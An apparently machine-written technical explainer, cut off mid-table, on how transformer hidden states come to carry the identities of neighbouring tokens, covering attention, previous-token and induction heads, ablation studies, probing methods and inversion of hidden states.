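# How Transformer Hidden States Encode the Identities of Neighbouring Tokens

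## Tokens, positions and hidden states

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Each vector starts as a fixed entry for its token and changes as it passes through the network's layers. Its value after a given layer is the hidden state. Every layer includes a step called attention, which mixes in vectors from elsewhere in the text. After a few layers, the vector at one token can also carry the identity of the token before it, and sometimes of tokens two or three places away. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside such networks, often treats the hidden state at a token as a description of that token, which is convenient but not always reliable.

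*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation. Its basic design is still in use, and Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* notes how closely large models from 2024 and 2025 resemble GPT-2, from 2019.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes this process for Pythia-70m, a small open model made for research. It notes that the pieces need not match stems or suffixes, so a plural ending may have no token of its own, and that a token usually includes the space in front of it. Pythia-70m's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. BERT, a Google model from 2018,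 has about 30,000, and most of the late-2026 models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* have between 115,000 and 250,000.

A position is a place in the token sequence. A name that the tokenizer splits into four tokens takes up four positions and has four hidden states at every layer. The token next to one piece of the name may therefore be another piece of the same name.

The example throughout is the sentence "She moved to New York last spring". Its seven words are all common, so each can be treated as one token. The position of interest is the fifth, "York". The offset of any other token is its signed distance from "York", negative to the left and positive to the right.

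| Token | She | moved | to | New | York | last | spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Offset from "York" | -4 | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Open to attention from "York" in an encoder | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open to attention from "York" in a causal decoder | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Position 5's own token is "York". Its neighbours are the tokens up to three places away on either side, so "She", four places away, is not one of them.

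The model next looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. In Pythia-70m, the token "The" is number 510, so vector 510 in the table is the starting vector wherever "The" occurs. The length of these vectors, called the model's width, is 512 in Pythia-70m, 768 in the smaller version of BERT, and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-style models that Allen-Zhu trained in *Physics of Language Models* (2025).

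The model has to encode word order separately. The original transformer adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on position. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) also adds a position vector, plus one that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to. Most recent models add nothing to the embedding and instead rotate certain vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position. In all these designs, the starting vector at "York" contains nothing about "New" or "last". Pythia-70m starts from the same vector for "York" in "the Duke of York". The model's layers add any information about neighbouring tokens that later hidden states contain.

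### Layers and the residual stream

Each layer has two parts. One is attention, and the other is a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each computes a new vector of the same width and adds it to what is already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the hidden state at one position after l layers, and h(0) is the starting vector. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added at that position so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A 12-layer model produces 13 vectors per position, counting the starting one, and 91 in total for the example sentence.

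Solinsky and Pakhomov study the separate vectors that each part of the model adds. These are easy to confuse with the "hidden states" that common software libraries return, which are the running sums. Here, "hidden state" means the running sum.

The formula doesn't show the order in which a layer applies attention and the MLP, which differs between models. In Pythia, both work in parallel on the same input. In the more usual arrangement, which *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes, the layer adds the attention output first and passes the result to the MLP. The MLP can then use information that attention has just brought from a neighbouring token, whereas in Pythia no MLP can use that information until the next layer.

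The other difference is in normalisation, a rescaling that keeps the numbers in range. A typical modern layer normalises only the copy of the vector that it feeds into each of its parts, and leaves the sum unchanged. The original transformer normalises the sum after every addition, and BERT follows that design closely, so for BERT the formula holds only up to a rescaling at each step.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, so information about neighbouring tokens can persist through later layers. In the models they examined, the token embeddings mostly occupied a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information. They also found hints that some components remove information from the stream, so what an early layer adds may not last to the final layer.

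### Attention

Attention determines how much information each position takes from every position it can access. Most models run many attention heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned matrices. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, while the full hidden state has 512.

An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at "York", the head takes the dot product of the query at "York" with the key at each position and divides each result by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head takes the weighted sum of the values. A learned matrix then maps this sum back to the width of the hidden state, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at "York".

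Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "New" a weight of 0.7, "York" itself 0.2, and the three earlier tokens 0.1 between them. Its output at "York" is then

W × (0.7 × value at "New" + 0.2 × value at "York" + a small remainder)

where W is the last matrix. The hidden state at "York" now includes something computed from the hidden state at "New". How much of "New" that something preserves is another matter. The value is a compressed version of the vector at "New", and the learned matrices settle which features get through. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from and what information it takes are separate questions. A large weight on "New" does not by itself show that the identity of "New" has arrived. Some heads do put most of their weight on offset -1, whatever the words are, and researchers call them previous-token heads.

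Attention heads compute values from hidden states. In the first layer, the hidden state at "New" is still only the starting vector for "New". By the second layer, it may also contain information from "moved" and "to", and a head at "York" that attends to "New" can copy some of that information. Information from "to" can therefore reach "York" directly or through "New", but the attention weight on "to" reflects only the direct route.

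The basic attention computation does not favour near positions over far ones. Any position open to attention is one step away, so "She" is as reachable from "York" as "New" is. A head's preference for the preceding token is learned. Many current models restrict some layers to a window of recent tokens, but the windows Raschka lists are all at least 128 tokens long, so they always include a neighbour three places back.

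Vaswani and colleagues apply the MLP "to each position separately and identically". At "York", it transforms the vector and adds the result back at the same position. If that vector already contains a trace of "New", the MLP can turn the combination into something that stands for the American city, but it cannot bring in information from the position of "New". Attention is therefore the only step in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, as both Solinsky and Pakhomov and Allen-Zhu explicitly state.

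Some recent models are not standard in this respect. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers add, at each position, a learned weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it:

h'(t) = h(t) + w0·h(t) + w1·h(t-1) + w2·h(t-2) + w3·h(t-3)

Each w is a list of weights, one for every coordinate. At "York", the convolution mixes in "New", "to" and "moved" without any attention. Two open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since adopted similar short convolutions. Other designs use a lookup table for short runs of tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) proposes a module called Engram, in which the last few tokens together select stored vectors that then feed into the hidden state. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar scheme. With such a table, "New York" can have its own entry, which the vector at "York" receives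 directly. In some hybrid models, most of the mixing happens in recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from left to right. One NVIDIA model of October 2026 has 40 recurrent layers and only eight attention layers. Much of the direct evidence about neighbours comes from BERT and the Llama models of 2023 and 2024, which have none of these additions.

### Encoders and causal decoders

The kind of transformer determines which neighbours can influence the hidden state at "York". In an encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to every other in every layer. In a causal decoder such as GPT or Llama, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

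In a causal decoder, replacing "last spring" with "in March" changes no hidden state from "She" to "York" at any layer. The vector at "York" can still carry information about "last", but only as a prediction, since the model's task at "York" is to predict the next token. BERT's vector at "York" can carry information from the actual word. A finding that the following token can be recovered from the hidden state therefore means different things in the two kinds of model.

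The training tasks also differ, and both use the vector for more than describing its own token. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by choosing 15% of the tokens at random and having the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a special mask token. At a masked position, the model cannot see the original token and has to predict it from its neighbours. One in ten of the chosen tokens was left unchanged, which somewhat encourages the model to keep information about the position's own token too, although it cannot tell which unmasked tokens it will have to predict.

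Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, describes each hidden state in a causal decoder as doing two jobs at once, storing context for later positions and predicting the next token. A record of "New" in the hidden state at "York" might help with both. A later position may need to know which city the sentence is about, and what follows "New York" differs somewhat from what follows "York". Kim studied the two jobs by training models that give each its own set of layers and comparing them with ordinary decoders, including one with 12 layers and a width of 768, the same dimensions as the smaller BERT.

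### What the vector at "York" is about

Researchers have long described the hidden state at the position of "York" as representing the word "York". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) identifies this assumption in three common practices. The first is drawing attention weights as lines between words, although above the first layer the weights connect mixtures of several words. The second is adding up the attention a position receives over many layers, as if the position represented the same thing in each. The third is training probes, small models that predict some property from a hidden state, to find facts about a word without checking how much information about the word the hidden state still contains.

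The habit persists because it saves words. Solinsky and Pakhomov adopt it openly, and their own example shows how it can mislead. Given "one deer", they would say that the model places a feature for "singular" on the token "deer". The feature at that position describes the animal correctly, but "deer" has the same form in the singular and the plural, so the evidence that there is only one comes from "one", the token at offset -1.

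A hidden state can also hold facts about other tokens without holding their identities. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which one character fills a bottle with beer and another fills a cup with coffee. Their experiments indicate that the vector at "beer" comes to include markers of whether the associated character and object each came first or second in the story. These markers do not record whether the character was Bob or Carla. Likewise, the vector at "York" might represent an American city without keeping enough information about "New" to identify the preceding token.

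In 2021, Elhage and colleagues chose the term "residual stream" over the older "embedding", partly because they believed the stream "often dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token". They did not measure how often this happens or for which tokens. For the example sentence, the question is how much of the vector at "York" can be used to identify "New", "to" or "last", and at which layers.

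## How attention copies a neighbour's identity into a position

Elhage and colleagues divide the work of an attention head between two circuits. The query-key circuit sets the attention weights, and the output-value circuit sets what the head adds to the residual stream. Copying the identity of "New" into the vector at "York" takes both. If a head at "York" puts all its weight on offset -1, its output is

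W_O × W_V × h("New")

where h("New") is the hidden state at "New", W_V is the matrix for values and W_O is the head's last matrix.

### Finding the preceding position

A head that always attends to the preceding token, whatever the tokens are, must use information about position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that a head without positional encoding cannot do this. Their counterexample is a text with repeated tokens. Identical tokens produce identical keys, so the head cannot favour one of their positions over another.

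Rotary encoding, which most recent models apply inside attention, solves the problem. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are.

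Suppose a head computes the same key at every position, and a query equal to that key turned back by one token's rotation. Every query now lines up exactly with the key one place before it. A pair that turns by g radians per token adds cos(g × (d - 1)) to the score of the token d places back, up to a constant factor. Here are the scores for two fast pairs:

| Places back (d) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
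|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair turning 1 radian per token | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | -0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pair turning 0.75 radians per token | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 | -0.21 |
| Sum | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.27 | -0.35 | 0.75 |

The first pair alone would also favour the token seven places back, because by then the arrow has turned almost a full circle. The second pair removes that false match. At "York", which has only four tokens before it, multiplying the sums by ten before the softmax gives "New" a weight above 0.99. In longer texts, a head needs more than two pairs, because two line up again 26 places back.

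Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024, that closely resemble this construction. One of the 16 heads in its first layer attends to the preceding token and relies on the fastest pairs, which most of the model's heads hardly use. Another head attends to the preceding token only if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text, so it brings in a neighbour's identity only occasionally.

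Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced the source of the unvarying query and key in a 12-layer Llama-style model with 127 million parameters. The first layer's MLP adds a vector with a large component that is the same at every position. A head in the second layer builds its queries and keys almost entirely from that component. On random tokens, this head gives the preceding position an average weight of 0.99. The weight fell to 0.03 when the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, but was 1.00 when they replaced the output with its average, which removes everything specific to a token. Inside the head, the fast pairs locate the preceding token, and removing them lowers the weight to 0.08. The slow pairs lower every position's score by about the same amount, which keeps all but the nearest one below zero. Removing them lowers the weight to 0.75.

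Models that add a position vector to the embedding can get the same result another way. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the position vectors follow sine waves, moving one place along the text again rotates them, and the query and key matrices can learn to undo that rotation. BERT's position vectors are learned. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues that found some BERT heads attend mostly to the preceding position and others mostly to the following one. An encoder can therefore also copy a neighbour's identity from the following position (offset +1).

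Researchers usually identify previous-token heads by averaging each head's attention from each position to the one before it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) does this on sequences of random tokens, so that meaning and grammar cannot affect the score. The score, which measures only attention weights, is highest in GPT-2 small for head 11 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 2, counting from zero.

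### What the head writes

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the copy as a remapping, in which token a's embedding is multiplied by W_V and then W_O. The result is a different vector that can still represent a. Later parts of the model can recognise it if the mapping keeps different tokens distinguishable, but some mappings don't. In models slightly larger than the ones they studied in detail, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Such a head could add "singular" to the vector at "York" without identifying the previous token as "New".

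A small example shows how one vector can hold two tokens. Let the hidden state have four coordinates, and let every embedding use only the first two:

| Token | to | New | York | Old | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two coordinates | (0, 4) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |

Suppose a previous-token head has a combined matrix W_O × W_V that takes the first two coordinates of its input and writes them into the last two. From "New" it computes

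(1, 2, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 1, 2)

and the residual stream at "York" becomes

(3, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 2) = (3, 1, 1, 2).

The first two coordinates still give "York", and the last two give "New". Nothing about the own token has changed.

Real attention is less clean. With weights of 0.7 on "New", 0.2 on "York" itself and 0.1 on "to", the last two coordinates become

0.7 × (1, 2) + 0.2 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 4) = (1.3, 2.0).

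The result does not exactly match any token, but it is still much closer to "New" than to any other. As the attention weights become more even, the result approaches an average from which no individual token can be identified.

### When the directions overlap

If the head writes its copy into the first two coordinates, which the current token also uses, the vector at "York" after "New" becomes (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3). "Town" after "Old" gives (2, 0) + (2, 3), which is also (4, 3), and so does "New" after "York". It is therefore impossible to recover either token from this vector alone. At best, one could guess which pair is more likely in ordinary text.

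Partial overlap does less damage. With three coordinates, let the copy go into the second and third. "York" after "New" then gives

(3, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (3, 2, 2).

The first two coordinates are now (3, 2), so reading them as the position's own token gives the wrong answer. But a third coordinate of 2 can only come from "New", and subtracting the copy of "New" leaves (3, 1) in the first two coordinates, which is "York". Both identities can still be recovered, but this takes an extra step.

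Some overlap between heads is unavoidable in real models. Each head writes into a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily use completely separate ones. But a model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head would need 9,216 dimensions to give every head its own subspace, and the models of that shape in this literature have 768. Sharing causes less interference in high-dimensional space than the small example suggests. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, so each contaminates the other slightly.

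Fittschen and colleagues wrote previous-token heads into a model by hand, putting each position's own token into one 64-dimensional subspace and the preceding token into another. The vectors for different tokens share a large common component, which would make every token partly match every other. The researchers therefore compared identities using only the 24 directions in each subspace where the vectors have the least energy, which leaves the shared component out.

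### Reaching two and three tokens back

One way to bring "to", at offset -2, into the vector at "York" is with a head that attends two places back. Barbero and colleagues prove that with rotary encoding, for any query and any distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at that distance. The construction for the preceding token attends two places back if the query is turned back by two tokens' rotation. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a theoretical construction with a separate first-layer head for each distance. After a single layer with heads for distances one and two, each position holds its own token and the two before it.

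One head can also attend to tokens at several distances. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) discusses a construction in which a single first-layer head spreads its attention over a position and the ones just before it. The weights must differ with distance, because equal weights would produce the same sum for "to New" and "New to".

The other way is a relay of one-step copies. Extend the example to six coordinates, with the last two free for offset -2. After the first layer, the vector at "New" holds its own token and its predecessor, "to":

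"New": (1, 2, 0, 4, 0, 0)

"York": (3, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0)

In the second layer, another previous-token head at "York" reads the middle two coordinates at "New" and writes them into the last two:

"York": (3, 1, 1, 2, 0, 4)

The vector at "York" now encodes the identity of "to", although no head has attended from "York" to "to". A third layer could add "moved" in the same way. Alternatively, a second-layer head could attend from "York" to "to" and copy the identities of both tokens encoded there, "to" at offset -2 and "moved" at offset -3.

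A model can gather more tokens into a position by using more heads or more layers. Each position starts with one token. A layer with H heads can add the contents of H other positions, so it multiplies the number of tokens held by at most H + 1. To hold its own token and the three before it, a position needs three heads in one layer or one head in each of two layers. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) uses the product of these factors across layers in a lower bound, under an assumption about the attention patterns. To match contexts of k tokens, a two-layer model needs a number of first-layer heads proportional to k, while a deeper model can use a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of k.

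These constructions show what a transformer can represent, but there is less evidence about what trained models do. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and suggested that relays might make the latter unnecessary. Their two-layer model gives this idea little support. Its previous-token head also attended somewhat to the token two back, and removing all the chained copies from the model's output made little difference to its predictions. They expected relays to matter more in larger models.

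DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested relaying in larger models, over much longer distances. If each layer can attend to W positions including the current one, then after L layers a vector can depend on tokens up to L × (W - 1) places back. They stress that this is a limit on possible influence and does not guarantee that useful information arrives. In their experiment, five open models read a text containing a secret code, with attention limited to the most recent 512 positions, and then had to pick the code from four candidates. Just after the code's position had dropped out of reach, accuracy was 32% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B, where guessing would give 25%. The better models must have picked up the code's identity from vectors at other positions. The experiment did not measure how often this happens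 for ordinary neighbours two or three tokens away, which attention can always reach directly.

### Why training produces the copy

The best-understood use for a record of the preceding token is induction. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the model predicts B. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found attention heads that do this in two-layer models without MLPs, and named them induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raises the predicted probability of that token.

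Suppose the example text goes on to a later sentence and reaches "New" again:

1. At the first "New York", a previous-token head has already written a copy of "New" into the vector at "York".
2. At the second "New", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from "New". It computes its keys from the copies of preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at "York".
3. The head attends to "York", takes the own token from the vector there, and raises the probability of "York" as the next token.

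The induction head computes the key at "York" from the identity of its neighbour, the first "New", and the value from the identity of "York" itself, so it needs to read the two separately from one vector. Without the copy, nothing would connect the second "New" to "York". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the two positions "initially have no shared information", which is why the mechanism takes two attention layers.

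It also explains why a model would store a neighbour's identity at a position where it doesn't help predict the next token. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) points out that later induction requires a position to take in its predecessor's identity even in this case. Training adjusts the model to reduce errors at every position, and errors at the second "New" depend on what the vector at the first "York" contains.

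Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key one place earlier, in a proportion that training sets:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 - s) × key(j - 1)

Blended keys can each reflect two tokens without a previous-token head. Ordinary one-layer models never develop induction heads and gain little from long contexts. Olsson and colleagues measure this gain as the fall in loss (prediction error) from the 50th to the 500th token of a text. In ordinary models with more than one layer, the gain grows abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 as induction heads form, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and lowering the loss by one nat multiplies the typical probability of the right answer by about 2.7. With blended keys, one-layer models also showed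 the gain, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training than usual.

Fittschen and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the copy helps the model. They wrote an induction circuit, including previous-token heads, by hand into an otherwise random model and trained it on 30 million words of English. Its perplexity, a measure of error that is the exponential of the loss, was 70.5, against 88.4 for a model with an ordinary random start. The advantage fades because the ordinary model soon develops its own circuit. The location of that circuit is largely accidental, since three training runs from the same random starting weights had no previous-token head in common.

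Training data also affects which attention heads form. When Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on strings of matched brackets, it formed few previous-token heads and no induction heads, whereas a model trained on sequences of parts of speech formed both.

Not every model needs the copy for induction. Elhage and colleagues note that models with position vectors in the residual stream, such as GPT-2, can use a second method based on positions. A model could find the earlier "New", take its position and attend one place further on. Rotary models keep no position vector in the stream, so there is a stronger case that training rewards them for recording the neighbour.

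### Removing and restoring the copy

If later heads depend on the copy, removing previous-token heads should damage induction. In the small model of Fittschen and colleagues, removing two of them cut one induction head's attention to the correct position from 0.70 to 0.01. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar test on three larger models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy on an artificial induction task to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. However, the intact models scored only 1% to 4.8%, and removing matched random heads from OLMoE also cut its score, from 4.8% to 1.3%.

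Kim gives a better test on ordinary text. Kim trained an ordinary 12-layer decoder twice, from different random seeds, on 20 billion tokens of web text. Its strongest previous-token head gives the preceding position 0.75 of its attention on average. Kim removed the three strongest such heads and measured the rise in loss, then did the same with heads that attend little to the preceding token. Kim measured this rise specifically on copyable tokens, which complete a two-token sequence that already appeared more than 64 positions earlier.

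| Heads removed | Rise in loss on copyable tokens (nats) | Rise in loss on all tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest previous-token heads | 0.300 | 0.096 |
| Control heads | 0.018 | 0.025 |

A 0.300-nat rise in loss lowers the typical probability of the right answer by about 26%, compared with less than 2% for the control heads. Most of the increase falls on copyable tokens, where induction should help. These make up about 19% of the total, so loss on the remaining tokens must have risen by roughly 0.05 nats on average, compared with about 0.03 for the controls.

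Removing three heads chosen for their importance might harm predictions for some other reason, so Kim also compared them with 100 random sets of three heads, counting how many correct predictions of copyable tokens each removal spoiled. In one seed, no random set did as much damage. In the other, two did, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In both seeds, removing the previous-token heads did significantly more damage than removing heads with similar attention statistics.

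Removing the heads shows that they matter. To test whether the specific predecessor matters, Kim used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Each test text was a 256-token segment followed by an exact repeat. In a segment containing A followed by B and, elsewhere, C followed by D, Kim swapped A and C in the first copy, so that it contained C followed by B and A followed by D. When the model reached A in the second copy, induction now favoured D instead of the original answer, B. Kim then restored only the output of the strongest previous-token head at B from the unaltered run, where the head had recorded A as the preceding token.

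This single change recovered 0.50 of the lost difference between the scores for B and D in one seed, and 0.26 in the other. Inserting an output from an unrelated text instead recovered practically nothing (-0.04 and -0.01). Full recovery was unlikely because other heads also carry records of the preceding token, and the vector at D still recorded A as its predecessor, so the model now had two matches.

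The unrelated outputs came from the same kind of head but recorded different tokens, and they failed to produce the effect. This indicates that the effect depends on the predecessor's identity, not merely on the head being active. However, the test only required the copy to distinguish A from C, which is far easier than picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

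## What it means to recover a neighbour from a hidden state

Whether "New" is recoverable from the vector at "York" alone depends on how the vector is read. In the weakest sense, "New" is recoverable if any mathematical function, however complicated, turns the vector into "New". A stricter sense requires that a flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can learn such a function from examples. A still stricter sense requires that a linear probe can recover "New" using only weighted sums of the vector's coordinates.

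### When some function exists

Causal decoders nearly always meet the weakest requirement. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, if training starts from random weights, two different prompts produce different hidden states at their last positions with probability one. In a longer text that begins "She moved to New York", a causal decoder's vector at "York" does not depend on later tokens, so it is the same as the last vector of the prompt "She moved to New York", and no other prompt has that last vector. A table of all possible prompts and their last vectors would therefore be enough to look up "New", and also "to", "moved" and "She".

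The proof takes two prompts, say this one and "She moved to Old York", and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is not zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last vectors. With these weights, a head at "York" attends almost entirely to the position where the prompts differ and copies the token there. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and they stay outside it after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

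Exceptions are possible, for example if two vocabulary entries have identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in real models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest two vectors in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits.

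The theorem can't be used to measure what a model does with neighbours, because it applies both to the adjacent token and to one 500 places back, and to both trained and random weights. The copying head in the proof belongs to a hypothetical model, and the real model need not have one. If "recoverable" only meant that some function from the hidden state to the token exists, neighbours would be recoverable at every distance and, judging by the collision searches, in every layer from the first onwards.

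Researchers have met the same problem elsewhere. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that if no two of BERT's vectors are identical, the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that giving each sentence a unique number would preserve just as much information, though the number would be far less useful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network's internal states can be matched to the steps of any algorithm if there is no limit on the matching function. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, which cannot perform the task.

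### Inverting stored hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the model and its hidden states at every position in one layer. At position 1, it tries vocabulary tokens until the model produces the stored vector, which identifies "She". It then keeps "She" fixed and repeats the search at position 2, and so on. By the time it reaches "York", it has already recovered "New" from the vector at "New". SipIt therefore recovers each token from the vector at that token's own position, given the tokens before it, and never has to recover a neighbour from a single vector.

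With a vocabulary of 50,000, SipIt needs at most 250,000 trials for these five tokens. An exhaustive search using only the vector at "York" would have to cover about 3 × 10^23 possible prompts, even if the length were known. Nikolaou and colleagues call recovery from the last vector alone "possible in principle" and leave an efficient method to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) incorrectly describes SipIt as working from one vector.

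On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a related method on GPT-2's last layer, again with one vector per position. The method recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, depending mainly on how many candidate tokens it checked at each position. Most failures involved common function words. After one wrong token, the computed vectors no longer matched the stored ones at later positions. This shows that those vectors depend on the exact tokens before them, but not that those tokens can be read from a single vector.

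These results matter for privacy because some systems send or store hidden states in place of text. Bell simulated an attacker who has 500 candidate texts and one vector, taken from a middle layer of Mistral-7B at the last position of a text. With the simpler kinds of noise, the nearest candidate was the right text 93% to 95% of the time, even when Bell added enough noise to badly distort the model's predictions. But this attacker only has to compare whole texts, which usually differ in many tokens. The result does not show that someone without a list of candidates could recover "New" from the vector at "York".

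### Classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches

A probe has to identify the neighbour without such a list of complete texts. Researchers train it on many hidden states paired with the correct neighbours, then test it on hidden states that were not used in training.

One common design is a classifier over the vocabulary. The linear version computes

p = softmax(W × h + b)

where h is the hidden state, p gives a probability for every token, and training sets W and b. A flexible version adds at least one hidden layer with a non-linear step. To see the difference, suppose two coordinates are (1, 1) or (-1, -1) after "New", and (1, -1) or (-1, 1) after "Old". No weighted sum of the two coordinates separates the cases, but a small network can learn that equal signs mean "New".

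Kim used linear classifiers with a separate output for each of the 8,192 most common tokens and one output, "other", for all the rest. At a width of 768, this keeps W to about 6 million numbers, compared with 38 million for a vocabulary of 50,000. However, a correct answer of "other" does not identify the token. Kim reports the average loss, which also reflects how much probability the probe gave to the right answer.

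Brunner and colleagues used a regression instead. Their probe predicts an input embedding from a BERT hidden state, and a search then picks the nearest actual embedding in the same sentence. They count how often this pick is right. Their examples are sentence pairs from a paraphrase research dataset and have 58 tokens on average, so a random pick is right about once in 58 tries, compared with once in 8,193 for a classifier with 8,193 outputs.

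Searching only the tokens in the sentence can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, "New" is at (1, 2) and "Old" is at (2, 3). Suppose the correct neighbour is "New" and the regression predicts (1.6, 2.6). This is closer to "Old", so a search of the whole vocabulary returns the wrong token. A search of the sentence's tokens returns "New", because "Old" is not in the sentence and "New" is the nearest token that is.

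BERT's input embeddings also include a position vector, which creates a second problem. A probe at "York" could learn to predict the preceding position's vector, and the search might then find "New" even if the hidden state contained no information about that word. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer, so this shortcut should help the probe most in early layers.

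A 50% success rate from one design therefore can't be compared directly with a 30% rate from the other. A fair comparison would have to give both designs the same candidates and remove position from the regression target.

### Stored or guessable

A probe that correctly predicts "New" from the hidden state at "York" may not be evidence of copying. In English text, the token before "York" is very often "New", so the probe can get the right answer from the identity of "York" alone. It could do this even from the starting vector for "York", which contains no information from neighbouring tokens.

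The useful quantity is how much the hidden state adds to what the own token already gives away. This report calls it leakage, a word that here implies no fault. Write N for the neighbour, X for the own token and H(N | X) for the lowest average loss that any predictor of N can reach from X. Then

leakage = H(N | X) - H(N | X, h)

Conditional mutual information measures how much information a hidden state carries about a neighbouring token beyond what the token at its own position provides. The simplest estimate is the loss of predicting the neighbour from that token alone (the bigram baseline) minus the probe's loss.

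Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose "York" follows "New" in 80% of cases, "of" in 15% and "in" in 5%. The baseline uses exactly these probabilities, while the probe gives the right token a higher probability each time:

| Actual preceding token | Probability from "York" alone | Loss (nats) | Probability from the hidden state | Loss (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
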